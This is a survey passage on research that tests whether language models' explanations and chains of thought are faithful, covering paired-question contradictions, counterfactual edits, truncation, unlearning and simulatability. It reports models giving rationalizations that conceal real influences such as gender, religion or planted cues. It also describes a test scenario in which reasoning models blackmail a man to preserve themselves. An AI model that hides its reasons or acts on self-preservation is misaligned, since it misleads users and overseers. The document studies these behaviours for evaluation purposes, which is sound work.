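Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned about the hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again. It answered no in 198 of 200 responses to the first question and 126 of 200 to the second. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might find it convincing.

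The full test had 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

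By this measure, 13.5 percent of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. Longer reasoning did not always help, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a much larger budget sometimes invented grounds for answers to questions it had previously declined for lack of information. These models are now old, and newer ones may have different rates.

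The researchers checked whether chance had affected the results by collecting ten times as many responses for the eight models with the lowest rates. On average, 76 percent of the pairs first counted as unfaithful still qualified, so the published rates for these models are probably somewhat too high.

The cause of the contradictions is harder to establish. Changing the order of a question might change which facts the model recalls, and its answer might then follow honestly from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that this is possible but think rationalization is more likely, partly because models often kept their facts the same for one version of the question and altered them for the other. The test does show that the model does not apply its stated argument consistently, so a reader could not use the remark about continents to predict its next answer.

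### Editing whole concepts

Explanations usually refer to concepts such as age or experience, not single words. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, therefore had one model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74 percent of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70 percent. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender.

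Their method gives each concept two scores. The explanation score is how often the model's explanations treat the concept as a cause. The effect score measures how far the edit moves the model's answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution P before the edit and P′ after it:

D = Σ_y P′(y) ln[ P′(y) / P(y) ]

Here y stands for each possible answer, and D is zero if the edit doesn't change the answers' probabilities. In the nursing example, the first applicant's share rose from 26 to 70 percent, so D = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. Gender had a large effect score and an explanation score of zero. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores across all the concepts in a question.

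On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that this order means little. One question asked which of two men, one rich and one poor, was incompetent. The GPT models almost always declined to choose and gave ambiguous evidence as the reason. When the question no longer mentioned the men's wealth, the models often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had therefore contributed to the refusal, probably because of safety training, but the models' explanations left this out.

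Scores on 30 medical questions were lower, ranging from 0.30 to 0.50. One question concerned the long-term treatment of a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It almost always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

This method is less accurate when concepts tend to occur together. If a patient is described as "67 and retired", removing the age leaves "retired", which strongly hints at it, so the measured effect of age will be too small. Matton and colleagues suggest changing such concepts together.

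### Small effects across many decisions

A bank also needs to find influences that are too weak to decide most cases. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on job applications, loans and university admissions. A language model proposed concepts that might affect the decisions, based on 30 inputs for each task. For each concept, it then rewrote up to 2,500 inputs in two ways, once to strengthen the concept and once to weaken it.

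Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one response and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed.

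To separate such a small effect from chance, the study used McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the two versions get different decisions. Random variation should change about as many decisions in one direction as in the other, so a clear imbalance suggests a real effect. The study also divided the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of concepts tested, because among 100 concepts with no influence, about five would pass the undivided threshold by chance.

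The study reported a concept only if the model cited it in at most 30 percent of the responses where the decision had changed. The remaining effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 points. Gender effects favoured women and racial effects favoured minorities. A few models also favoured formal writing or, in one case, knowledge of Spanish. The study uses "bias" for any systematic influence, whether or not it is unfair.

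Edits written by a model can be unnatural or change too much. One loan application, for example, combined the name Miguel Garcia with membership of a Hindu community. Herrewijnen and colleagues worry that synthetic inputs may contain hidden patterns that affect a model. Using synthetic text for both versions helps, because many of these patterns will then appear in both. A judge removed 42 percent of the proposed concepts because their edits also changed something else. The researchers also tested the pipeline by giving a model secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain applicants, and it detected 85 percent of these planted biases.

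One rule in this study is too generous to the models because it counts a concept as cited even when the response dismisses it as "not a factor". Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. If the background did influence the decision, that statement is more misleading than not mentioning the background at all, but Arcuschin and colleagues' filter would remove the case.

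Averages also can't explain an individual refusal. An applicant who wants to know whether religion decided their case needs many runs of their own application.

### Why mentioning everything earns no credit

Atanasova and colleagues devised a simpler test in 2023. They inserted a word into a question and counted the new explanation as unfaithful if the answer changed but the explanation did not mention the word. In an example from later work, Qwen2.5-72B was given a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and was asked whether the man was outdoors. It assigned a probability close to 100 percent to the answer that the text left this open. After the word "greyish" was inserted before "building", it put the probability that the text implied he was outdoors at 94 percent. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the colour.

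A model can get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole question as its explanation. Such an explanation mentions every word that mattered and every word that didn't, so the reader learns nothing. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore proposed the correlational counterfactual test, which measures whether explanations mention influential words more often than other words. They define the influence of an insertion as the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before and after it:

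I = ½ Σ_c |P(c) − Q(c)|

Here P(c) and Q(c) are the probabilities of answer c before and after the insertion. The test score is the correlation between I and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Using probabilities has an advantage over counting changed answers, because a shift from 49 to 51 percent can change the top answer, while a much larger shift from 1 to 49 percent may not.

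Many commercial systems don't reveal these probabilities. A year later, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, introduced a version that records only whether the top answer changed. Its scores closely track those of the original. Suppose a tester makes 100 edits with these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential | 15 | 5 | 20 |
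| Not influential | 25 | 55 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

For a table of this kind, the correlation is

φ = (15 × 55 − 5 × 25) / √(20 × 80 × 40 × 60) = 700 / 1,960 ≈ 0.36

The explanations mentioned 75 percent of the influential edits and 31 percent of the others. Only 20 percent of all the edits were influential, so 25 of the 40 mentions were of edits that made no difference. A mention therefore raises the probability that an edit mattered from 20 percent to only 37.5 percent.

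A wordier model might mention 19 of the 20 influential edits and 76 of the other 80. That is 95 percent of each group, so the correlation is exactly zero (19 × 4 = 1 × 76). An edit that the model mentions has a 20 percent chance of being influential, the same as any of the 100 edits. If the model mentions every edit, the correlation is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero, and the mentions again contain no information about which edits were influential.

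On a set of common-sense questions, Llama 2 70B's explanations mentioned 76 percent of the inserted words that changed its answer, its highest rate on the three datasets. But the explanations repeated much of the question, so the correlation between a word's effect on the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it was only 0.08. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, the explanations mentioned 71 percent of the influential words, and the correlation was 0.41.

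Correlation also depends on how many of the edits are influential, a weakness that Siegel and colleagues analysed in the later study. If the model in the table kept the same rates of mention, 75 and 31 percent, but only one edit in a hundred was influential, the correlation would fall from 0.36 to about 0.09. Such imbalances are common. On one dataset, only 1.4 percent of insertions changed the answers of Qwen2.5-72B. Siegel and colleagues therefore also asked for explanations of different lengths and measured how well mentions separate influential edits from the rest, using a measure that does not depend on the share of influential edits.

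Across 75 models, the larger and more accurate ones scored better on all these measures. But the questions were about everyday common sense, where there is little reason to expect a model to hide how it reached its answer. The inserted words were random adjectives and adverbs. The first study kept the 20 percent that a language model rated most natural, and the second kept only 5 percent because many of the others were still very odd. A mention also counts even if the explanation uses the word nonsensically.

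Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind are unsuitable for language models. They point out that a model may still label a review as positive after every word expressing a sentiment has been removed, because it can rely on what it learned in training. This is a problem for measuring how important the words are, but less so for testing explanations. As they note, an explanation that credited those words was probably wrong if the label stays the same without them.

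### Counterfactuals that the model writes

A user can also ask the model what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. A model predicts a high risk of heart disease and adds that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. Anyone can test that claim by running the case again at 110. Even if the claim is true, it could mislead the patient if the model would also have predicted a low risk at 130.

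To measure both problems, Mayne and colleagues used small prediction tasks about income, house prices and heart disease, with two to four features each. They ran seven models on every possible combination of values, so they knew the smallest change that would alter each prediction. When they simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked but changed the input far more than necessary. The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 always worked, but in the heart-disease cases its changes exceeded the smallest sufficient change by half the span of the dataset on average. In 46 percent of the cases where it had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors.

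When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97 to 36 percent. Across all models and tasks, only 15 percent were the smallest possible.

Chance and wording don't explain these failures. The researchers rewrote the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91 percent of the model's failed counterfactuals failed with every version. On the house-price task, rewording the request for a counterfactual in 20 ways made little difference. Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle either, since o3 always identified which of four cases was closest to the original.

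*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and pairs of sentences. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also made a larger share of their edits to words that people had marked as evidence.

Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance. This is compatible with the result from the study of reviews, because the tasks differ. Replacing "terrible" with "great" will usually change the verdict on a review, and a model can make that edit without knowing exactly where its verdict would change. The study of reviews also measured only how much of the text stayed the same and did not look for the smallest edit that would have worked.

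The doctor who hears that 110 would have meant low risk can therefore use that number as a starting point. Running the same case several times at each of 130, 125 and 120 will show roughly where the prediction changes.

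## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A tester can check whether a chain of thought helped to produce the answer by editing it and having the model answer the same question from the edited text. This requires access to the raw text and a way to put the edited version back, so outsiders can seldom do it with commercial systems that show only a summary. Most of the evidence comes from models with public weights or from developers who tested their own models.

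### Four edits from 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues devised the tests that later studies build on. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and its chains of thought averaged four sentences.

| Edit | What the tester does | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the text off early and asks for the answer | If the answer is the same, the model did not need the rest |
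| Inserted error | Makes one sentence wrong and lets the model continue | If the answer follows the error, the text affected it |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the text | If accuracy holds, the benefit did not depend on the exact wording |
| Filler | Replaces the text with dots | If accuracy improves over no text at all, extra computation helps whatever the text says |

In one question, 30 percent of an imaginary population own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2 percent of the population own at least four. The researchers then replaced 24 with 20 in the reasoning. The model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent.

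The reasoning changed the answer to more than 60 percent of algebra problems, but to less than 10 percent of questions in three school science sets. Inserting errors into the reasoning gave nearly the same ranking of the eight tasks as truncating it. Paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy, and filler did not improve it, so neither hidden signals in the wording nor extra computation seems to explain why reasoning helped this model. Other models may differ. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites models that learned to solve problems with the help of filler.

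On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than the largest model did, presumably because the largest model could answer more of the questions without reasoning first. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not say how much weight each test deserves, because they had no independent knowledge of the model's real reasoning.

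### Three readings of the same result

The following example is constructed. A model answers 100 questions with a chain of thought. When a tester cuts each chain in half, 80 answers stay the same. When the tester inserts an error instead, 15 answers follow it. The 20 answers that changed after truncation may include some of these 15, so the model visibly depended on the text in 20 to 35 cases. The other 65 to 80 have several possible explanations:

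- The model had settled on its answer and wrote the reasoning after the fact.
- The question was easy, and the model solved it twice, once in the text and once without it.
- The model used the text but noticed the inserted error and silently repaired it.

Repairing an error can explain only why the answer did not follow it. An answer may stay the same when the reasoning is cut short because the first half already contained everything the model needed.

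The tester can next ask for an answer with no reasoning. If most of the 80 answers now change, they depended on the first half of the text. If they stay the same, the model did not need the text, but it may have written the reasoning after the fact or solved the question twice. Both would produce the same answers, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the model. The continuation sometimes shows that the model corrected an inserted error without saying so, for example when the error is "3 × 4 = 15" and a later line uses 12.

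The tester also needs to know which answer the error implies, because an answer can change by chance. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses intermediate steps that a program can use to calculate the decision. It counts a case as strongly faithful only if the model's decision matches the program's both before and after an edit to the steps. A match before the edit shows only self-consistency, since the model could have reached the same decision by a shortcut.

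In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) sorted real cases in a similar way. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, corrupted one step of the reasoning, and had the model continue from that step.

| Questions | Accuracy before editing | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
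| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model followed errors more often on tasks it found harder. The split between ignoring and correcting an error is much less certain, because the language-model judge classed between 4 and 89 percent of the remaining cases as "ignored", depending on its instructions. The 40.9 percent figure is probably too high. In a random sample of the hard reasoning questions, two human annotators found that the model had followed the error in 24 percent of cases, whereas the automatic labels gave 44 percent. Even 24 percent is higher than the rate on the other two sets.

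Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the variation to difficulty, but the kind of error can matter too. On one set of hard arithmetic problems, the model followed 64.5 percent of altered numbers but only 18.6 percent of misleading statements in words.

A small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning followed errors in 2.7 percent of cases on the exam questions and 16.8 percent on the hard reasoning problems. Jia and Mu suggest that its training had taught it to check its own steps. A low rate can therefore mean that the model reasoned carefully, rather than that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer.

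### Long chains in reasoning models

Newer reasoning models write much longer chains. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut these chains off after each sentence and made the model answer at that point. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. They excluded questions that the models could answer without reasoning, so easy questions do not explain the result.

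They then altered 20 percent of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95 percent when they came after it. Part of this gap may arise because the researchers also removed everything after the boundary in the first condition, so no later sentence could restate the correct numbers.

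Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no influence on the answer. Much of that text is double-checking, though. Removing a check that found no mistake doesn't change the answer, but the same check might have changed it if there had been a mistake.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers, given partway through the reasoning, with a second model's judgments of whether the same unfinished text had reached an answer yet. It measured the gap in how fast the two became accurate as more text appeared. For DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, the gap was 0.505 on exam questions that mainly require recall, where the model could give its final answer long before the text revealed one. The gap was only 0.010 on graduate-level science questions, where the two improved together, as they should if the model was working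 the answer out in writing. The contrast was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, with gaps of 0.334 on the recall questions and 0.185 on the science questions.

### Resampling from one step

An edit can change more than the tester intends. Many chains end with a line such as "The answer is 12", and a model may just copy that answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) put a wrong final line after correct working. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63 to 100 percent of cases, while a model with 32 billion did so in about 1 percent. With small models, a tester should therefore remove the final line before altering the steps above it.

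Truncation has a different weakness, which *Thought Anchors* (2025) points out. If the model always writes a necessary sentence late in its reasoning, the forced answers will be poor at every point before that sentence. The earlier steps then seem to contribute nothing, even if they led the model to it. The paper's alternative is to go back to just before a sentence S and let the model write the rest again many times. It keeps the runs in which the new sentence T differs in meaning from S, and compares their answers A′ with the answers A from runs that contain S:

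importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of change that Matton and colleagues used for edits to the question.

The idea in S may still come back a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer reappeared. They applied this to a test scenario in which a model can protect itself by blackmailing a man over an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them hardly changed what the models did (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

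This is good evidence that the sentences about survival did not cause the blackmail. It is weaker evidence against self-preservation as a cause, because the scenario in the prompt stayed the same and could have influenced the plan even without those sentences.

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns into the model's reasoning. Sentences the researchers wrote had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. If a model ignores an edit written by researchers, this may be because the edit does not fit the surrounding text.

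### Removing the knowledge behind a step

Deleting a fact from the written reasoning leaves it in the model's weights, so Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) changed the weights in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. For each step in a chain of thought, they trained a copy of the model until it was less likely to produce that step's content words. They then had the copy answer the question without writing any reasoning. If the answer changed, they counted the step as faithful.

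Such training could simply damage the model, so the researchers asked each copy other questions from the same dataset. On average, at least 94.8 percent of its answers stayed the same. Accuracy on a general test fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

They tested four small models on four sets of questions and compared the effect of removing knowledge with that of inserting errors. Removing knowledge changed more answers in 12 of the 16 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B on science questions, for example, it changed 40 percent of answers, while inserting errors changed 16 percent. For Phi-3 on questions that require several facts, removing knowledge changed 22 percent of answers and inserting errors changed 50 percent.

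If the answer never changes, the training may have failed to remove the knowledge, the model may have had another route to the answer, or the reasoning may have been unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower limit on faithfulness. This is a lower limit only if every changed answer is good evidence of faithfulness. Some steps state the answer, and training a model not to produce such a step could make that answer less likely even if the rest of the reasoning was invented.

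This test also measures something different from truncation. The altered copy writes no reasoning, so a changed answer suggests that the model relied on the knowledge in the step, not that it needed to write the step down. Reasoning written after the fact can therefore pass if it states the knowledge the model relied on. People could not identify the influential steps by reading, and their ratings of how well a step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the measured effect of removing it.

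### Testing the tests on known cases

To judge these tests, researchers need models whose real reasons they know. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such models by giving two copies of a model different false facts. One copy might learn that the singer Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should say no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

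A test succeeds on such a pair if it gives the faithful explanation the higher score. Guessing would succeed half the time. These are some of the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B:

| Test | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma | Several steps, Qwen | Several steps, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Filler | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
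| Inserted error | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

No test beat chance in every measurement, and none clearly beat it on questions that required several steps. Paraphrasing, which here counts a changed prediction as a sign of unfaithfulness, was the most reliable. It beat chance in five of eight measurements, including one on analogies, but never by much. Truncation and filler did well on factual questions with Qwen but worse than chance with Gemma.

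Versions of the tests that gave only a yes or no did far worse. With Qwen, truncation's score on facts fell from 0.75 to 0.03. Ties probably account for much of this drop, because a yes-or-no test often gives both explanations the same verdict and the scoring counts a tie as a failure. The benchmark is also weakened because the researchers wrote most of the explanations to fit the planted facts instead of using the models' own, and because the planted facts often failed to take hold in the analogies.

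*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared newer measures on two models, having established by an outside criterion which model was more faithful. All the measures found a statistically significant difference between the models, but only two kinds ranked them correctly. One uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to assess whether the reasoning is sufficient for the answer. The other measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the network's representation of each token. A measure that blocked the network's access to parts of the text ranked the models in the wrong order.

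Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same chain. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava applied other tests to chains that had failed a planted-cue test because they omitted the cue. Many of these chains, more than half in some models, were faithful by those other tests.

High scores mean even less if developers train a model to achieve them. *CRoS* (2026) reports that rewarding models for changing their answers when their reasoning was truncated made that reasoning shorter and less informative, so the models had to guess when part of it was missing. Rewarding them for following errors inserted into their reasoning discouraged them from correcting themselves.

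### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer. For it to be an explanation, they require the stated reasoning to be sound, to affect the answer, and to include all the relevant causes. In one of their examples, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer. They also argue that a network computes along many paths at once, and that a single line of text can describe only some of them. Yet of the 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought that they examined, 244 treated the text as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 on medicine.

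Their requirement that reasons affect the answer is hard to apply when either of two reasons would have been enough, as with the loan applicant who has no income and large debts.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that critics confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning, since any short text has to leave out most of a large computation. Barez and colleagues partly accept this, saying that an incomplete chain of thought can still provide enough insight for a particular task, and that text that affects the answer is better than text that doesn't, even if it omits other causes.

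An experiment by Macar and colleagues shows that written reasoning can affect a model's answer and still omit a cause of that answer. They took chains of thought that had been influenced by a cue planted in the prompt but did not mention it. They then pasted increasingly long portions of this reasoning into prompts without the cue. The more of it the model received, the more often it gave the answer the cue had suggested.

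Other critics argue that reasoning text is informative when a task is too hard to do without it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that they could not solve, with clues to the answers. Some clues had to be worked out, such as an email saying that the answer was four more than the solution to a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta. The puzzle's solution is 11, so the answer is 15.

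METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without reasoning in writing. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This is strong evidence that models write down the working they need, but weaker evidence that they are honest about where it came from. Under METR's relaxed definition, a model that showed the calculation would count as faithful even if it said it had seen the numbers in a dream. When METR counted models as faithful only if they acknowledged the clue, they often failed, even with complex clues.

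The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different things. A model may need to write out a loan applicant's income and debts to calculate their ratio, in which case an auditor can expect to find that calculation in the text. But refusing applicants from a particular neighbourhood takes hardly any calculation, so a model could do it without mentioning the neighbourhood.

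## Testing whether the explanation predicts what the model does

If a model's explanation correctly says that it based its prediction on a patient's age, a doctor who reads the explanation should be better at guessing what the model will predict for a similar patient aged 40. To test many explanations this way, researchers have an observer predict a model's answers with and without its explanations, then compare the two success rates. *Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a model's answers with the help of its explanations. The test needs no planted cue, so it still works on models that ignore such cues.

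### When the explanation gives the answer away

In the simplest version, the observer predicts the answer that the explanation supports. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that the observer may succeed without learning anything about the model, because the question alone may be enough to guess the answer or the explanation may state it. For example, one question asked what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and the explanation for the answer "exhaustion" was that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted.

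Such leakage does not make an explanation bad. Explanations that people had written for two datasets leaked the answer about 85 and 97 percent of the time. Hase and colleagues therefore kept the leaking explanations but scored them separately. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer, in their case a small language model, can predict the answer from the explanation alone. In each group, the gain G is the observer's accuracy with the question and explanation minus its accuracy with only the question. The final score is the plain average of the two gains:

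LAS = ½ (G_leaking + G_non-leaking)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 70 to 95 percent, while the other 100 lower it from 60 to 55 percent. The overall gain is 22 points, but the adjusted score is (25 − 5)/2, or 10 points.

### Predicting the answer to a different question

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked observers to predict a model's answers to questions other than the one it had explained. They call this version of the test counterfactual simulatability. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

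In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is mostly Muslim and that people there do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it said the opposite. The explanation was sensible, but it misled readers about how GPT-4 would answer.

For each explanation, language models wrote several related questions. People then decided which answer the explanation implied for each question, or that it implied none. Two measures use the questions with an implied answer:

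- *Precision* is the share of these questions on which the model gave the implied answer.
- *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between these questions, so it is higher when the explanation covers a more varied set.

On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision averaged 80 percent across GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chains of thought did no better than explanations written after the answer. Precision had almost no correlation with people's ratings of how plausible the explanations were (about 0.02), although the raters agreed with each other reasonably well (about 0.4). This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging an explanation's faithfulness by reading it.

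The test can detect bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83 to 38 percent. But the 80 percent figure is hard to interpret, because nobody measured how well people could predict the answers without an explanation. A wrong prediction can also come from a difference in knowledge between the person and the model. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, it may still answer that pigs cannot, because it does not class pigs as omnivores.

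### Gains across 18 models

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues added the missing comparison and replaced invented questions with real cases. Six of their seven datasets contain records of people, paired with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. For each record, they found another in the same dataset that differed in at most two features, so both described plausible people. The seventh dataset has moral dilemmas about a vehicle that must hit one group or another.

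The test has four steps:

1. The model under test answers a question about one case and explains its answer.
2. A predictor, which is another language model, sees the question, the answer and a second case. It predicts the model's answer to the second case.
3. The predictor makes another prediction with the explanation added.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the model's actual answer.

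With 1,000 pairs from each dataset, the study had 7,000 pairs in all, and it averaged the results of five predictors. Its main measure is *normalized simulatability gain*:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the predictors' accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, so the normalized gain is 30 percent. If it rises from 60 to 66 percent, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 40, so the normalized gain is 15 percent.

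Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0 to 36.5 percent after normalization. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, a normalized gain of 35 percent. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest score, and scores rose steadily with size within the Qwen 3 family. There was no such trend among the commercial models, and letting two of them reason for longer made little difference.

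No explanation can make a model perfectly predictable if its answers vary at random. To find the highest possible score, Mayne and colleagues ran two models many times and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always knew each model's most common answer. That predictor would score 78 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B, but the models' explanations scored only 36 and 35 percent. Random variation therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100 percent.

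The scores also depend on the predictors. Without explanations, predictors wrongly expected the model's answer to change in 17 to 39 percent of the cases where it stayed the same. With explanations, they did so in 12 to 20 percent. Explanations may therefore improve the scores partly by making predictors less likely to expect a change, which they could do without stating the model's real criteria. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answer also produced most of the gain.

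Predictors that started out more accurate improved less. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 79.4 to 84.2 percent and Qwen3-32B from 65.0 to 76.9 percent, normalized gains of 23 and 34 percent. Scores from studies that used different predictors are therefore not directly comparable.

The differences between datasets were even larger, and explanations were least informative on the topics where a hidden bias would matter most. The average normalized gain was 43 percent for diabetes but only 6 percent for the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B on the dilemmas, it was −30 percent, so the predictors would have done better without its explanations. On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, two models scored only 9 and 3 percent.

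### Explanations that misled every predictor

In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. The stated principle therefore cannot have been the deciding factor. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

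Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. Among the ten models for which they report a rate of such explanations, it ranged from 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B. The rate was 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The label is somewhat too strong, because it also covers cases in which the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation.

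Mayne and colleagues also looked at which differences between two records went with misleading explanations. In the income data, such explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. In the breast cancer data, they were 1.8 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to put complicated criteria into words and are not hiding social bias. That is reasonable for the medical and income data, but it explains the dilemma with the four men and four women less well.

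### No gain on surprising behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues obtained a much less favourable result with CHIVE, their collection of surprising behaviours and tested edits to prompts. Five predictors, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and judged whether a particular edit, such as renaming the parameters max and min, would change the model's behaviour. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B did not improve their predictions overall.

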